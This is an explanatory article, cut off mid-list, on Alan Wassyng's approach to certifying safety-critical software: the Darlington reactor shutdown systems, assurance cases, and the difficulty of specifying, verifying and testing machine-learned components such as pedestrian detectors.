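# Alan Wassyng on Certifying Safety-Critical Systems That Use Machine Learning

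## Who is Alan Wassyng, and what does he think a safety argument must show?

Alan Wassyng is a software engineer at McMaster University in Ontario, Canada. He works on safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage, and much of his thinking comes from the licensing of computerised shutdown systems at a Canadian nuclear power station. People in his field now also ask whether anyone can show that a system is safe when part of its behaviour comes from machine learning, in which a program learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Wassyng has published little directly on this question. His main works on it are a 2019 lecture and a 2021 survey with four co-authors, and neither gives a yes-or-no answer. He has written in much more detail about what safety arguments in general must show.

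### The Darlington shutdown systems

A shutdown system, separate from the computers that run the plant day to day, monitors a reactor's measurements and stops the reactor, or "trips" it, when they leave safe limits. The Darlington Nuclear Generating Station in Ontario had two shutdown systems, the first in Canada to use software to decide when to trip the reactor. By the late 1980s the utility, Ontario Hydro, had written and thoroughly tested the programs, but its requirements documents lacked detail, as Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum recount in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (2011). The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no experience of judging such a system. Bill Kelly, a retired engineer from the utility's successor company, said in his talk *Parnas Tables* that in 1987 the Board lacked confidence in the product, the process and the people.

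The Board asked the computer scientist David Parnas for advice, and he proposed comparing mathematical tables. Engineers from the utility and the reactor's manufacturer wrote tables specifying exactly what each shutdown system should do. Analysts then worked through the code and wrote a table for every subprogram, giving its outputs directly in terms of its inputs. A team independent of the analysts compared the two sets of tables and investigated every mathematical difference. The results went to the regulator in a long walkthrough. Wassyng, then a consultant to Ontario Hydro, led one of the teams that turned code into tables, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's biographical page *Alan Wassyng*.

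The work was slow. Kelly shows a routine with 34 executable lines whose tables would fill about 21 pages, and the complete set took up 24 binders. He also estimates that interest on the station's construction debt was about $1.8 million a day, which helps explain why the utility agreed to a method it disliked. The Board granted a provisional licence in 1990 but allowed no changes to the software and ordered a redesign, because after any change it would have had to repeat the whole verification to be sure the system was still safe.

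Wassyng was a senior member of the team that developed the new method and carried out the redesign. This time the engineers wrote the requirements and the design as tables from the start, so that they could check the work in smaller steps, first the design against the requirements and then the code against the design. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, report that the team verified roughly 70% of more than 200 functional blocks with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Engineers argued by hand that the remaining blocks were correct. They also repeated by hand everything the tools had done, because a fault in a tool could have hidden a fault in the software.

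In the lecture *Formal Methods for Certification of Control Software*, Wassyng (2019) listed what the regulators did before modern safety arguments. They approved about 20 process documents in advance, audited the development for compliance with them, audited what the process produced, and witnessed tests in the plant. He does not name Darlington on the slide, but its diagram of documents matches the life cycle of the Darlington redesign. The regulators picked a slice through the finished system instead of rereading everything, and had the developers walk them through it. The developers could not know in advance which slice it would be.

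Wassyng ran a software consulting business for 15 years before he returned to academia at McMaster. In 2007 he helped found the Software Certification Consortium, an informal group of researchers, industry engineers and regulators. Two years later he founded the McMaster Centre for Software Certification with his colleagues Tom Maibaum and Mark Lawford, and became its first director.

### Certification and assurance cases

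Certification is a formal decision by a regulator or other authorised body that a system meets the requirements for use. People often confuse it with verification, as Wassyng complains in his abstract for the University of York's *CyPhyAssure School Modules*. Verification means checking that an implementation meets its requirements, while validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones. A certifier may use the results of both, but judges the system as a whole and usually comes from outside the organisation that built it.

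Under the older practice, a developer submitted its documents and the regulator had to work out from them why the developer thought the system was safe. An assurance case sets out that reasoning as an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a particular property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander note in *Safety Cases* (2021) that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need a safety case before certification.

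Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which breaks a claim into sub-claims until each one ends in evidence. Take an invented reactor, which is not one of Wassyng's own examples. Its vessel can withstand a pressure of 12.0 megapascals (MPa), and its shutdown system has one rule: shut down when the pressure exceeds a set point of 11.0 MPa. A very small safety case for it would have three levels:

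- **Claim:** the shutdown system stops the reactor before the pressure can burst the vessel.
  - **Sub-claim:** a trip at 11.0 MPa always comes early enough.
    - **Evidence:** an analysis of how fast the pressure can rise in each possible accident.
  - **Sub-claim:** the software trips the reactor at 11.0 MPa, to within 0.1 MPa.
    - **Evidence:** a mathematical comparison of the code with the rule, and test results from the plant.

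Wassyng thinks such diagrams have made systems safer by getting engineers to question their own arguments, although he finds the structure of most of them ad hoc.

### The two claims

Wassyng gave the 2019 lecture at a spring school in York for early-career researchers working on the assurance of robots. He told them that he was no expert in robotics but believed his group's methods would carry over. He placed two claims at "the heart of a safety argument": that the requirements are correct and complete, including all the safety requirements, and that the implementation complies with its requirements within some stated tolerance. He added, with a "Ha!", that this might be enough if engineers could do everything perfectly.

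The invented reactor shows why the argument needs both. Suppose that in the worst accident the pressure rises by 0.3 MPa a second, and that the shutdown rods take two seconds to work. The software may trip as late as 11.1 MPa. If it trips then, the pressure climbs another 0.6 MPa and peaks at 11.7 MPa, inside the limit. Now suppose the analysts overlooked an accident in which the pressure rises twice as fast. The peak becomes 12.3 MPa and the vessel can burst, even though the code met the requirement. Testing the code against the requirement could not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the requirement.

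Wassyng also requires completeness. In the Darlington redesign, the conditions in each table could not overlap, and together they had to cover every possible input. Lawford and Wassyng set out both checks formally. A table with one row for pressures above 11.0 MPa and another for pressures below it fails the second check because it leaves out a reading of exactly 11.0. This check is powerful, but it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include. If nobody considered what the system should do when a pressure sensor breaks, a table can cover every pressure and still omit that case.

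The words "within some stated tolerance" are there because physical equipment never matches a formula exactly. In an example from Lawford and Wassyng, a coolant temperature of 500.3 kelvin becomes 3.4 volts at the sensor, then 2,785 counts in a converter, then 500 kelvin in the program, so some precision is lost before the software uses the reading. The verifier needs a stated tolerance to know how much loss is acceptable, and whoever sets the requirement has to leave room for that loss, as the figure of 11.1 MPa above does.

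Wassyng considers validation the more neglected of the two jobs. He called it the most important result that his field should work on, and his impression was that engineers mostly do it very poorly because it is so difficult. Kelly makes a related complaint about the Darlington exercise, which in his view cost more than $30 million without increasing safety, and concentrated on meeting requirements with too little attention to meeting objectives. Wassyng and colleagues consider it misleading to judge the approach by that first, very costly effort, because the team had to verify software that was already finished. They found the redesigned process much more effective. That is a fair answer on cost, but it doesn't address Kelly's point about objectives, because a more efficient comparison of code with requirements still doesn't check the requirements themselves.

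### Why checking the hazards is not enough

Some engineers advocate a shorter approach, in which they list the ways the system could cause harm and then check that the implementation eliminates or mitigates each one. Wassyng told his audience that this was not close to equivalent to his two claims.

His objection is partly about interactions. Requirements that look sensible individually can undermine each other, and this applies to ordinary functional requirements as well as safety requirements. Suppose the invented reactor must also average its pressure readings over the last five seconds, so that electrical noise does not stop the plant. When the pressure rises steadily, this average lags two and a half seconds behind the true value. At 0.3 MPa a second, the lag adds 0.75 MPa to the peak, raising it from a safe 11.7 MPa to 12.45 MPa. The list of hazards would still include a trip for high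 pressure, and a tester who held the pressure steady at 11.5 MPa would see the trip work. A thorough hazard analysis on the shorter route might well have considered late trips, but the analyst would then be examining the requirements together, as Wassyng asks.

He also said he felt "very strongly" that the argument must confirm that the system delivers what people expect of it. When a system doesn't, users find workarounds that damage the safety the engineers built in. An unnecessary trip at a nuclear station is expensive, Lawford and Wassyng point out, because coal or gas plants have to make up the lost power. If the invented reactor tripped needlessly every week, its operators would be tempted to raise the set point or disconnect a sensor, and the check against the list of hazards would not have revealed that risk.

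Hazard analysis is still necessary because it provides the safety requirements. Wassyng wants it to cover the development process too, to find single points of failure in the evidence, such as relying on testing alone or expert opinion alone. His remedy is to add other kinds of evidence, such as mathematical verification or simulation. These need requirements written in a formal notation, which he admitted is a huge task for some systems.

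### Product, process and people

Both claims are about the product. Most software standards have focused instead on whether the developer followed a good process, an approach Wassyng spent years criticizing. He and Maibaum had argued in *A Product-Focused Approach to Software Certification* (Maibaum and Wassyng, 2008) that makers of critical products cannot regulate themselves and that outside bodies must certify their work. The fullest criticism came in *On Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, 2010), which begins with the American standard for baby walkers. That standard prescribes physical tests, including a measurement of the force needed to tip a walker over. Regulators test the walker and are most unlikely to study the manufacturer's development process. To certify a pacemaker, by contrast, they used generic standards for software processes. The paper compares this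 to a murder trial "based solely on circumstantial evidence". A good process gives statistical confidence in a company's products as a whole, but any particular product may still be bad.

Wassyng and colleagues understood why regulators had taken this approach. Nobody agreed on what to measure in software, and testing could not make up for that, because software lacks the continuity of physical things. A beam that holds 100 and 200 kilograms will hold 150, but a program that works for two inputs may fail for one in between. They also conceded that product tests have limits. Canada, for example, banned baby walkers altogether because it concluded that the problem was the idea of the product, not how well companies made it.

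It is harder to tell how far the three meant to take the argument. The 2010 paper kept an "idealized" process, in effect an agreed list of documents every developer must deliver, but it would have let certifiers ignore the quality of the process the developer actually followed. In the slides *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases* (2010), Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues went further and called process irrelevant to certifying software applications. Yet the 2011 paper on Darlington uses the phrase "certification tripod of people, process, product", adding only that a regulator need not treat all three parts equally.

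By 2019 Wassyng was stating the qualification outright. He said he had spent years promoting product focus, but "in addition to, not instead of" an examination of process and people, and that the product included all of its documentation. In his other lecture at the school, *Practically Formal Development and Assurance of Complex Software-Intensive Safety-Critical Systems* (Wassyng, 2019), he presented this as consistent with his earlier work, saying his group had always based product-focused certification on some notion of an idealised process. That is only partly right, because the 2010 paper had required only a list of documents, which is much less than an inquiry into how people really worked.

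The Darlington redesign provides the best reason for the change. A regulator who examines one slice of a system learns directly only about that slice. To conclude that the rest is equally good, the regulator needs grounds for believing that competent people followed the same procedures throughout, as Wassyng and colleagues concluded in 2011. Kelly had doubts about what the verification had achieved, but he reached a similar conclusion. He held that software makers must demonstrate that their software is correct, as well as make it correct, and that "this means process".

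## What is lost when a component is learned from data, and has safety research kept up?

At Darlington, engineers could write down exactly what the software had to do, then read the code to check whether it did so. They can do much less of either with a component learned from data. One example is a pedestrian detector, a program that receives images from a car's camera and reports where people are so that the car can brake for them. Engineers build one by collecting many images, paying people to mark the pedestrians in them, and running a training program that adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the detector's output mostly agrees with the marks. Wassyng does not analyse such a detector in the 2019 lecture or the 2021 survey, so applying his two claims to it, that the requirements are complete and that the implementation complies with them, is an inference from his general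 account.

### Nobody can fully define a pedestrian

The invented reactor's rule used a single number, the pressure. The detector's rule would begin "if there is a pedestrian ahead", so somebody would have to define "pedestrian". The definition would surely include a person in a wheelchair, but it is less clear whether it should include a child on a scooter, a worker standing waist-deep in a manhole, or a cyclist who has got off to push. Engineers can settle each case they think of, but Wassyng's first claim requires completeness, and nobody can show that the list of cases is finished. A longer definition in words would not help much, because the program receives pixels. Each row of a Darlington table stated a condition on the software's inputs, so engineers could check that the rows covered every possible input. Nobody knows how to write such a condition for a pedestrian in terms of the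 brightness of a million pixels, which is why engineers need machine learning.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey from the University of York, likewise call "pedestrian" "an inherently unspecifiable concept". In practice, labelled images are used instead of a definition, and each labeller relies on their own idea of what a pedestrian is. They cite an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Pedestrians are probably easier to label than web pages, but a definition would still have mattered in the doubtful cases.

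The detector's tests usually rely on the same labels. If the labellers overlooked people in wheelchairs, just as an accident was overlooked in the reactor example, the detector learns to ignore them, and ignoring them counts as a correct answer in the test.

Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) mention this loss in a single clause of *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, where they write that systems based on machine learning "are not developed based on requirements, design trace-ability or functional needs", and cite another paper for the point. Traceability here means being able to follow each requirement through the design to the code that carries it out. They also list dangers in the training data, such as too few or unrepresentative examples, and mismatches between what a model has learned and the environment where it is used. These points fit the inference from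 Wassyng's two claims, but the paper doesn't develop the argument.

### Nobody can review the weights

The second claim runs into a different difficulty. Darlington's analysts could work through the code one subprogram at a time. A reviewer can print out every weight in a detector but cannot check the weights one by one against the requirements, because no particular weight carries out a particular requirement. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies that apply mathematical verification to learned components. One concludes that human inspection is a workable way to verify ordinary programs but not neural networks. According to another, examining a network's design generally cannot establish whether it is correct, because its behaviour comes largely from its training data.

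Some properties of a network can still be proved mathematically. One family of methods computes with ranges instead of single values. If a unit in the network computes twice its first input minus its second, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then its output must lie between −1 and 2. A program computes such ranges layer by layer through the network. If every value in the final range means "pedestrian", the network will give that answer for every image within the starting ranges. Testing could not establish this for so many images.

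But someone has to state the property before it can be proved, and for image recognition the usual property is that small changes to a given image don't change the answer. Such a proof is useful, though the answer may still be wrong, and the proof covers only images very similar to ones engineers already have. Newcomb and Ochoa also found that the studies dealt with small or medium-sized networks and included little real-world validation.

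### What testing alone can establish

The safety argument therefore depends largely on testing, though Wassyng did not want such an argument to rest on testing alone. To see how much testing can establish, suppose the detector misses a pedestrian with probability *p* at each encounter. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it passes them all and that chance is below 5%, engineers can rule out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

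To show that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, the engineers need about 30,000 tests without a failure. If it fails once, they need about 47,000 tests in total. Even if the detector passes, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet 20 pedestrians a day could still miss about two people a day.

Car makers set much stricter targets. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from a target of less than one failure in 100 million hours for a system that keeps a car in its lane. By the same arithmetic, confirming that rate by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving.

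The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and come from real operating conditions. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but they probably show one neighbourhood and the same few people, so they don't count as 30,000 independent tests. Rare conditions are a bigger problem. If one encounter in 1,000 happens in snow, a representative set of 30,000 includes about 30 in snow. A perfect score on those 30 shows only that the detector misses fewer than one person in ten when it snows.

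Statisticians have found ways to weaken some of these assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives cautious bounds for tests that may not be independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider a collection of starting beliefs about the software and calculate the most pessimistic prediction any of them allows. These methods guard against overconfidence in the numbers, but someone must still decide whether each test passed, which for the detector means deciding whether there was a pedestrian.

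### Why a retrained model needs fresh evidence

Suppose the engineers find that the detector does badly in snow, add snowy images and train it again. Training can alter any of the weights, so they cannot confine the change to one module, as a programmer often can with ordinary code. The retrained model is a different function from the one they tested earlier. The old model might have missed two people in 10,000, all in snow, while the new one misses one in 10,000, always a child on a scooter in daylight. The average has improved, but the old model's clean record on scooters is no longer reliable evidence that the detector will spot them. Darlington's regulator faced a milder form of this problem when it froze the software after licensing.

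The old record can still be useful. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a conservative method for using an old system's failure history as evidence about a replacement that engineers believe to be better. According to the paper's entry in Britain's 2021 research assessment, there was no consensus on how to reason formally about such upgrades, and the mathematics revealed possible fallacies in more informal reasoning. The belief that the new version is better needs its own evidence, which for a retrained detector means new tests.

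One way to get them is to run the new model in the car without giving it control. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a scheme by Guissouma and colleagues in which several retrained "shadow" versions run in parallel with the active one. Monitors check all of them against formally stated safety properties, and a shadow version replaces the active one only when it proves safer or more robust. This produces evidence from real roads, but it can't fully show what would happen if the new model were in charge, because the car responds to the old one. Manufacturers also want to react quickly to incidents, and Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, found that several problems in updating AI-based driving functions quickly and safely were still open.

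### York's reply: specify what you can

The researchers at York accept that nobody can specify a learned component completely, but they still see a use for requirements. Shahbeigi and Hawkins favour partial specification, which they take from Salay and Czarnecki. Engineers write down properties that the component must have, even though these do not define the concept. They might describe a pedestrian as a jointed wireframe, for example, or require the detector to recognise a distorted image whenever a human driver could. Shahbeigi and Hawkins admit that it is hard to tell when a partial specification is enough, and they expect monitoring during operation to fill some of the gaps.

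They are less hopeful about traceability, for which they found few concrete solutions. Each round of retraining can weaken the link between the original requirements and what the model does. They suggest that engineers attach an explicit argument to every link, explaining why the lower-level requirements are enough to satisfy the higher-level one.

The lane-centring case study by Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues is an attempt to do this with real numbers. The car is 1.8 metres wide and drives at 31 metres a second in a lane of 3.7 metres, which leaves 0.95 metres on each side. A learned model finds the lane markings in camera images, other software estimates the car's position from them, and a controller steers. The team worked downwards from the safety of the whole car to figures that a machine-learning engineer can measure:

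| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Stays in the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Error in sideways position never exceeds 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Learned model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Recall is the share of real markings that the model finds, and precision is the share of its reported markings that are real. Shahbeigi and Hawkins stress in their survey that none of these measures safety directly, because a miss on an empty road counts the same as a miss in front of the car. The case study partly deals with this by examining how long errors may last, since 143 bad frames in a row can take a moving car out of its lane, while a single one hardly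 matters.

The team also separates random errors from systematic ones. If the model fails every time the car meets a certain kind of worn marking, the error is systematic, and good average performance does not make it acceptable. Engineers must remove such failures during development, and if they can reproduce any failure during validation, they must go back through the safety process. The team starts with a narrow set of conditions, such as sunny weather, and adds others, such as rain, until the set covers all relevant conditions in which the system is meant to operate.

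This is a real advance on only requiring the detector to report visible lane markings. Its weakest part is the accuracy figure. The team assumes that errors in successive frames make further errors more likely, and calculates that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, an accuracy of 0.973. It then settles on 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors, and cites other safeguards in the car and validation results without showing how they justify the difference. The limits on recall and precision still come from the stricter calculation. Another requirement limits the average squared position error to 0.66 metres, but a squared error is in square metres, and an average can hide a few large errors.

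The team leaves several matters to later work, including requirements for the training data, how much confidence each figure deserves, and a general method that others could follow. Lane markings are also a favourable case because their dimensions are standardised, unlike those of pedestrians. The team could use the minimum length of a standard marking, 30 centimetres, to decide what counts as a false detection.

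Another paper, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), tries to connect a model's performance to system safety for aircraft taxiing at an airport. A network looks for a particular kind of sign, and the system confirms a sign only after enough detections in a sequence of 12 images. As an illustration, if the system needs eight detections and the network finds the sign in 90% of images, the system misses only about one sign in 230, provided the errors are independent. But if mud covers the sign, the network may miss it in all 12 images. The hard part is again showing that the errors are independent.

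### The survey of 2021

Askarpour and colleagues asked where researchers were putting their effort. They had "an uneasy feeling" about the rapid spread of machine learning into safety-critical systems. They hypothesized that engineers had rushed to deploy it without thoroughly examining whether it introduced dangers that nobody could yet detect or mitigate. If so, there should be many more papers on using machine learning in such systems than on whether those systems were safe.

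The team worried that a keyword search of a large database would miss papers from the many subfields of machine learning, so it chose 16 conferences and journals in safety, software engineering and machine learning and went through the papers they published from 2015 to 2020. A paper's title had to contain "safety", "certification", "assurance" or "risk" together with a machine-learning term, and the team counted "Bayesian networks" and "Markov process" among those terms. The team also added relevant papers it already knew.

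They ended up with 140 papers. They counted 38 on using machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems, 36 on the safety of systems that contain it, and 74 on using it to analyse safety, with some papers in two groups. They had expected more papers on use than on safety, and thought the nearly equal counts were "too good to be true". They suspected that many papers on using machine learning in cars or robots never mention safety in the title.

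So they looked at two more conferences, the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium and the International Conference on Intelligent Transportation Systems, this time searching only for machine-learning terms. The gap there was large. The symposium had no paper on the safety of systems with learned components in six years, and the other conference had only a couple. The authors concluded that their hypothesis would have been true before 2020, when publications on the subject increased. They found the increase encouraging, but called the situation in the automotive field "disconcerting".

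How much can these counts bear? The paper's own figures do not quite agree with one another:

| Where the count comes from | Using ML in critical systems | Safety of systems with ML | ML as a tool for analysing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals in the text | 38 | 36 | 74 |
| Sum of the counts for the three research communities | 41 | 41 | 76 |
| Entries in the paper's own list | 41 | 36 | 74 |

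The list also includes one paper twice and gives two reference numbers to another. These errors are small, and tool papers lead by a wide margin however the papers are counted.

Some of the classifications are harder to defend. Two papers in the group on using machine learning in critical systems concern "safe screening", an optimisation technique that discards variables that cannot affect the solution. "Safe" here means only that the answer stays the same. The group on the safety of learned systems includes a paper on finding duplicated program code. A paper on assuring the safety of pedestrian detection at crossings is in the group on tools for analysing safety, where it plainly doesn't belong. The search terms also enlarged the tool group. About 20 of its papers have "Bayesian" or "Markov" in the title, and several look like conventional risk models, for ships striking ice or for work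 habits on Thai building sites.

The contrast with the vehicle conferences is suggestive, but one search dropped the safety words, which was bound to bring in more papers that simply use machine learning. That difference does less to explain the near absence of safety papers, since the broader search should have found them too. The authors also picked all the venues by hand, and the claim that things changed in 2020 depends on one year's publications. The survey is reasonable evidence of a gap in research on vehicles between 2015 and 2020, but weak evidence about safety research as a whole.

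### What newer reviews show

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon et al., 2021) covered the same years as Wassyng's survey but excluded papers that use machine learning to improve other techniques, which removes much of the survey's largest group. That group has continued to grow. *Safe and Secure Autonomy by Machine Learning Techniques* (Hassani, Alidoost Nia and Ebrahimi Atani, 2026) analysed 129 articles from 2018 to 2024 on using machine learning to make autonomous systems safe and secure.

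Research on whether learned systems are themselves safe has also grown, though unevenly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers 112 studies. Few appeared before 2020, and the number grew modestly from 2021 to 2023 and sharply from 2024. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), which is not limited to safety-critical uses, counts two publications in 2017 and a cumulative total of 94 by 2026, 57 of them from outside academic publishing. By contrast, Newcomb and Ochoa found that the yearly output of research on mathematical verification was steady from 2020 to mid-2025. Only seven of the 46 studies they reviewed explicitly discussed limitations or threats to validity.

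None of these reviews repeats Askarpour and colleagues' comparison, and their totals come from different searches, so they cannot show whether safety research has started to catch up with deployment. Machine learning is already being built into safety-critical systems, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) attributes this early integration to the technology's rapid advance. The extra research has not produced one method that is enough by itself. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review which found that formal verification, monitoring during operation and restrictions on a system's architecture each meet only some certification objectives.

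The imbalance of 2021 was still visible four years later in research on requirements, the subject closest to Wassyng's first claim. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report that the literature on requirements and machine learning is mostly about using AI to manage requirements. They found little work that systematically derives safety requirements for a learned component and connects them to the whole system's safety requirements.

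## What could an assurance case offer in place of a specification and readable code?

Before engineers start on a safety argument for a learned component they can neither specify nor read, they have the option of leaving it out. Wassyng began his 2019 lecture with this possibility. His example was a robot that fetches dirty clothes, washes and dries them, and puts them away. It might have to climb stairs with a full load, sort the clothes into compatible loads and judge which items can go in the dryer. He asked of the stairs and the sorting, "Do we really need to?" If people put sorted laundry into bins beside the machines, the robot doesn't have to do either task, and its designers may not need machine learning.

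He drew the same lesson for autonomous vehicles. Infrastructure could make them safer, though it would add cybersecurity problems. He also asked what happens when the vehicle has to go where there is no infrastructure. A car that must go wherever its owner likes needs a pedestrian detector, which a shuttle on a fenced track could almost do without. Simplifying the surroundings means giving up part of the task, possibly the part people wanted.

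In *Assurance of Conventional and Machine Learning Systems*, Alwyn Goodloe, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center, distinguishes two cases. Sometimes engineers could build a component conventionally, but machine learning is cheaper or gives better results. They can then still write down what the component should and should not do. In other cases nobody knows how to build it conventionally, and the only specification is a large set of data. Wassyng's question of whether engineers need machine learning matters most where a conventional design exists. Engineers probably do need it to recognise pedestrians on ordinary streets.

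### Separating protection from control

Engineers may still be able to keep machine learning out of the part of the system that safety depends on most. Wassyng called the physical and logical separation of control from safety "incredibly powerful". A protective system can be much simpler than the control system. At Darlington, each of the two shutdown systems had about 35,000 lines of code, while the control system had about 1 million. Engineers may be able to write formal requirements for the smaller system even if they can't for the larger one. Canadian nuclear regulations require this separation, which Maibaum and colleagues gave as an example of how powerful a smart, prescriptive rule can be.

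Suppose the owners of the invented reactor replace its control software with a learned controller that saves fuel. The shutdown system still trips at 11.0 MPa and its code stays the same, but the safety argument also relies on the pressure rising by only 0.3 MPa a second in the worst accident. If the controller set the valves in a way that raised the pressure by 0.5 MPa a second, a trip at 11.1 MPa would come too late, and the pressure would peak at 12.1 MPa, above the vessel's limit of 12.0. The engineers therefore have to show that the pressure cannot rise faster than 0.45 MPa a second whatever the controller does. This depends on the pumps and pipes, so they can show it without reading the controller's weights.

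A protective system works only if a simple program can recognise the dangerous condition and there is a safe state to move to. The reactor meets both requirements. With the pedestrian detector, the dangerous condition is that the detector has missed somebody in the car's path, so the protective system would have to recognise pedestrians too. More generally, Goodloe considers checks during operation ineffective where the only specification is a data set, because there is no usable specification to check against.

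Car makers can partly get round this by choosing a cruder condition. A car travelling at 14 metres a second, about 50 kilometres an hour, needs 21 metres to stop if its brakes take half a second to respond and then slow it by 7 metres a second every second. A protective system with a radar could brake for any solid object in the car's path within 21 metres, without identifying it. Engineers could specify that rule in terms of distance and speed, much as they specified the trips at Darlington.

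The rule would not account for everything a good driver notices. A driver who sees a child chasing a ball along the pavement slows down before the child reaches the road, but the protective system would do nothing until the child was in the car's path. It might also brake for a harmless metal plate. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a needless stop increases the risk of a collision from behind. Stopping is therefore a less dependable safe state for a car than for a reactor. The protective system would make the detector's failures less dangerous, but the safety case would still need an argument about the detector.

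### What Wassyng finds wrong with safety arguments

Most engineers would draw that argument in GSN. Wassyng values the questions it prompts, and says he has seen engineers and students pick up the basic idea very quickly. But he objects that they structure the diagram according to their own experience and preferences, and that many concerns cut across its branches. He sees an element of confirmation bias, since the author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe. When the system changes, he says, it is difficult or impossible to work out which parts of the argument the change affects. He also thinks the diagrams give people false confidence that their reasoning is rigorous.

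Wassyng, Singh and colleagues, in *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?* (2015), trace much of this to a step missing from typical diagrams, which show how a claim divides into sub-claims but not why the claim must be true if the sub-claims are. They attribute the omission to current practice rather than to the idea of an assurance case.

The small safety case for the invented reactor has the same gap. Its two sub-claims are that a trip at 11.0 MPa comes early enough and that the software trips within 0.1 MPa of that pressure. If the pressure rises by 0.48 MPa a second in the worst accident, a trip at exactly 11.0 MPa gives a peak of 11.96 MPa, and the vessel holds. But the software may trip as late as 11.1 MPa, which gives a peak of 12.06 MPa, and the vessel can burst. The main claim is then false even though both sub-claims are true, so a reviewer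 who checked each branch separately would find nothing wrong.

Such mistakes can survive for years. In *Assurance via Workflow+ Modelling and Conformance* (2019), Diskin, Annable, Wassyng and colleagues examined an example diagram that had been in the GSN community's own standard since 2011. The diagram's argument is that a control system is safe partly because engineers have dealt with all the identified hazards. That conclusion follows only if they identified every hazard, but the diagram attaches this assumption to a different step, which doesn't need it.

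In 2010, Maibaum and colleagues, including Wassyng, also objected that if every developer invents a new kind of argument, regulators have little chance to build up expertise in judging them. Civil engineers avoid this problem with prescriptive codes, which even state how strong certain concrete must be after 28 days. The team contrasted such "normal design" with radical design, in which part of the established method is missing, for instance because the technology is untried. By that description, a learned pedestrian detector is radical design, and regulators would have even less basis for judging it.

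### Writing the argument before the system

Wassyng's group proposed that experts write much of the argument before anyone develops the product, in an assurance case template. The template is an almost complete assurance case for one class of product. *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), by Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues, uses insulin pumps as an example. Some branches of the template are optional, because only some pumps have a built-in light. Others offer alternatives, because pumps use different connectors.

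The template describes each piece of evidence the finished case will need and states what must be true of it to support the claim. The 2015 paper illustrates the benefit with infusion pumps. Patients had died because of a buffer overflow, a software error that commercially available tools could easily detect. The US Food and Drug Administration then recommended that makers analyse all of a pump's software with such tools. Makers now knew to claim that the software was free of common errors and to support that claim with an analysis that left no problems unresolved.

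Such criteria would be valuable for learned components. The lane-centring team, for example, calculated the accuracy its model needed and then accepted a lower one. If a template had set the figure beforehand, the team could still have accepted less, but it would have had to record that it had done so and explain why the argument still held.

The top of the template contains Wassyng's two claims, about requirements and implementation, and two more. Later changes must not make the system less safe, and people must operate the system within its designers' assumptions. Hazards come lower down because nobody can prove that a hazard analysis is complete. *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262* (Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues), which the group wrote with researchers from Toyota, applies the idea to cars. ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional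 safety.

Templates suit products whose makers already know what works. The 2016 chapter states that its authors had no proof that one template could serve a whole class of products, only preliminary results for infusion pumps. A learned detector is a harder case, because experts would first have to agree on what evidence is good enough.

### Workflow+ and software updates

Templates led the group to Workflow+, a method it has been developing with General Motors for building assurance cases from models of the development process and its data. *Using Workflow+ to Assure Safety of Automotive Over-the-Air Software Updates* (Annable, Lawford and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides that Wassyng co-wrote, applies the method to cars that download new software. A skilled worker installing an update could inspect the car first, check that the update had worked and undo it if necessary. When a car updates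 itself, nobody is there to do this, so software must make all the checks, including which parts the car contains and their condition. Over-the-air updates also come far more often, and each one creates another variant of the car whose safety the maker has to assure.

Suppose a maker wants to send out an update that makes the emergency brake act more strongly. The slides don't contain this example, but Workflow+ would handle it roughly as follows:

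1. Before development starts, experts build a model of the work that safety requires. It contains every task, the data that each task uses and produces, and the conditions those data must meet. For instance, every hazardous event must have exactly one risk rating, and reviewers must have approved the judgements behind it.
2. As engineers do the work, they record it in a copy of the model. One entry might be unwanted braking on a motorway, together with its rating. The data can stay in spreadsheets or design tools.
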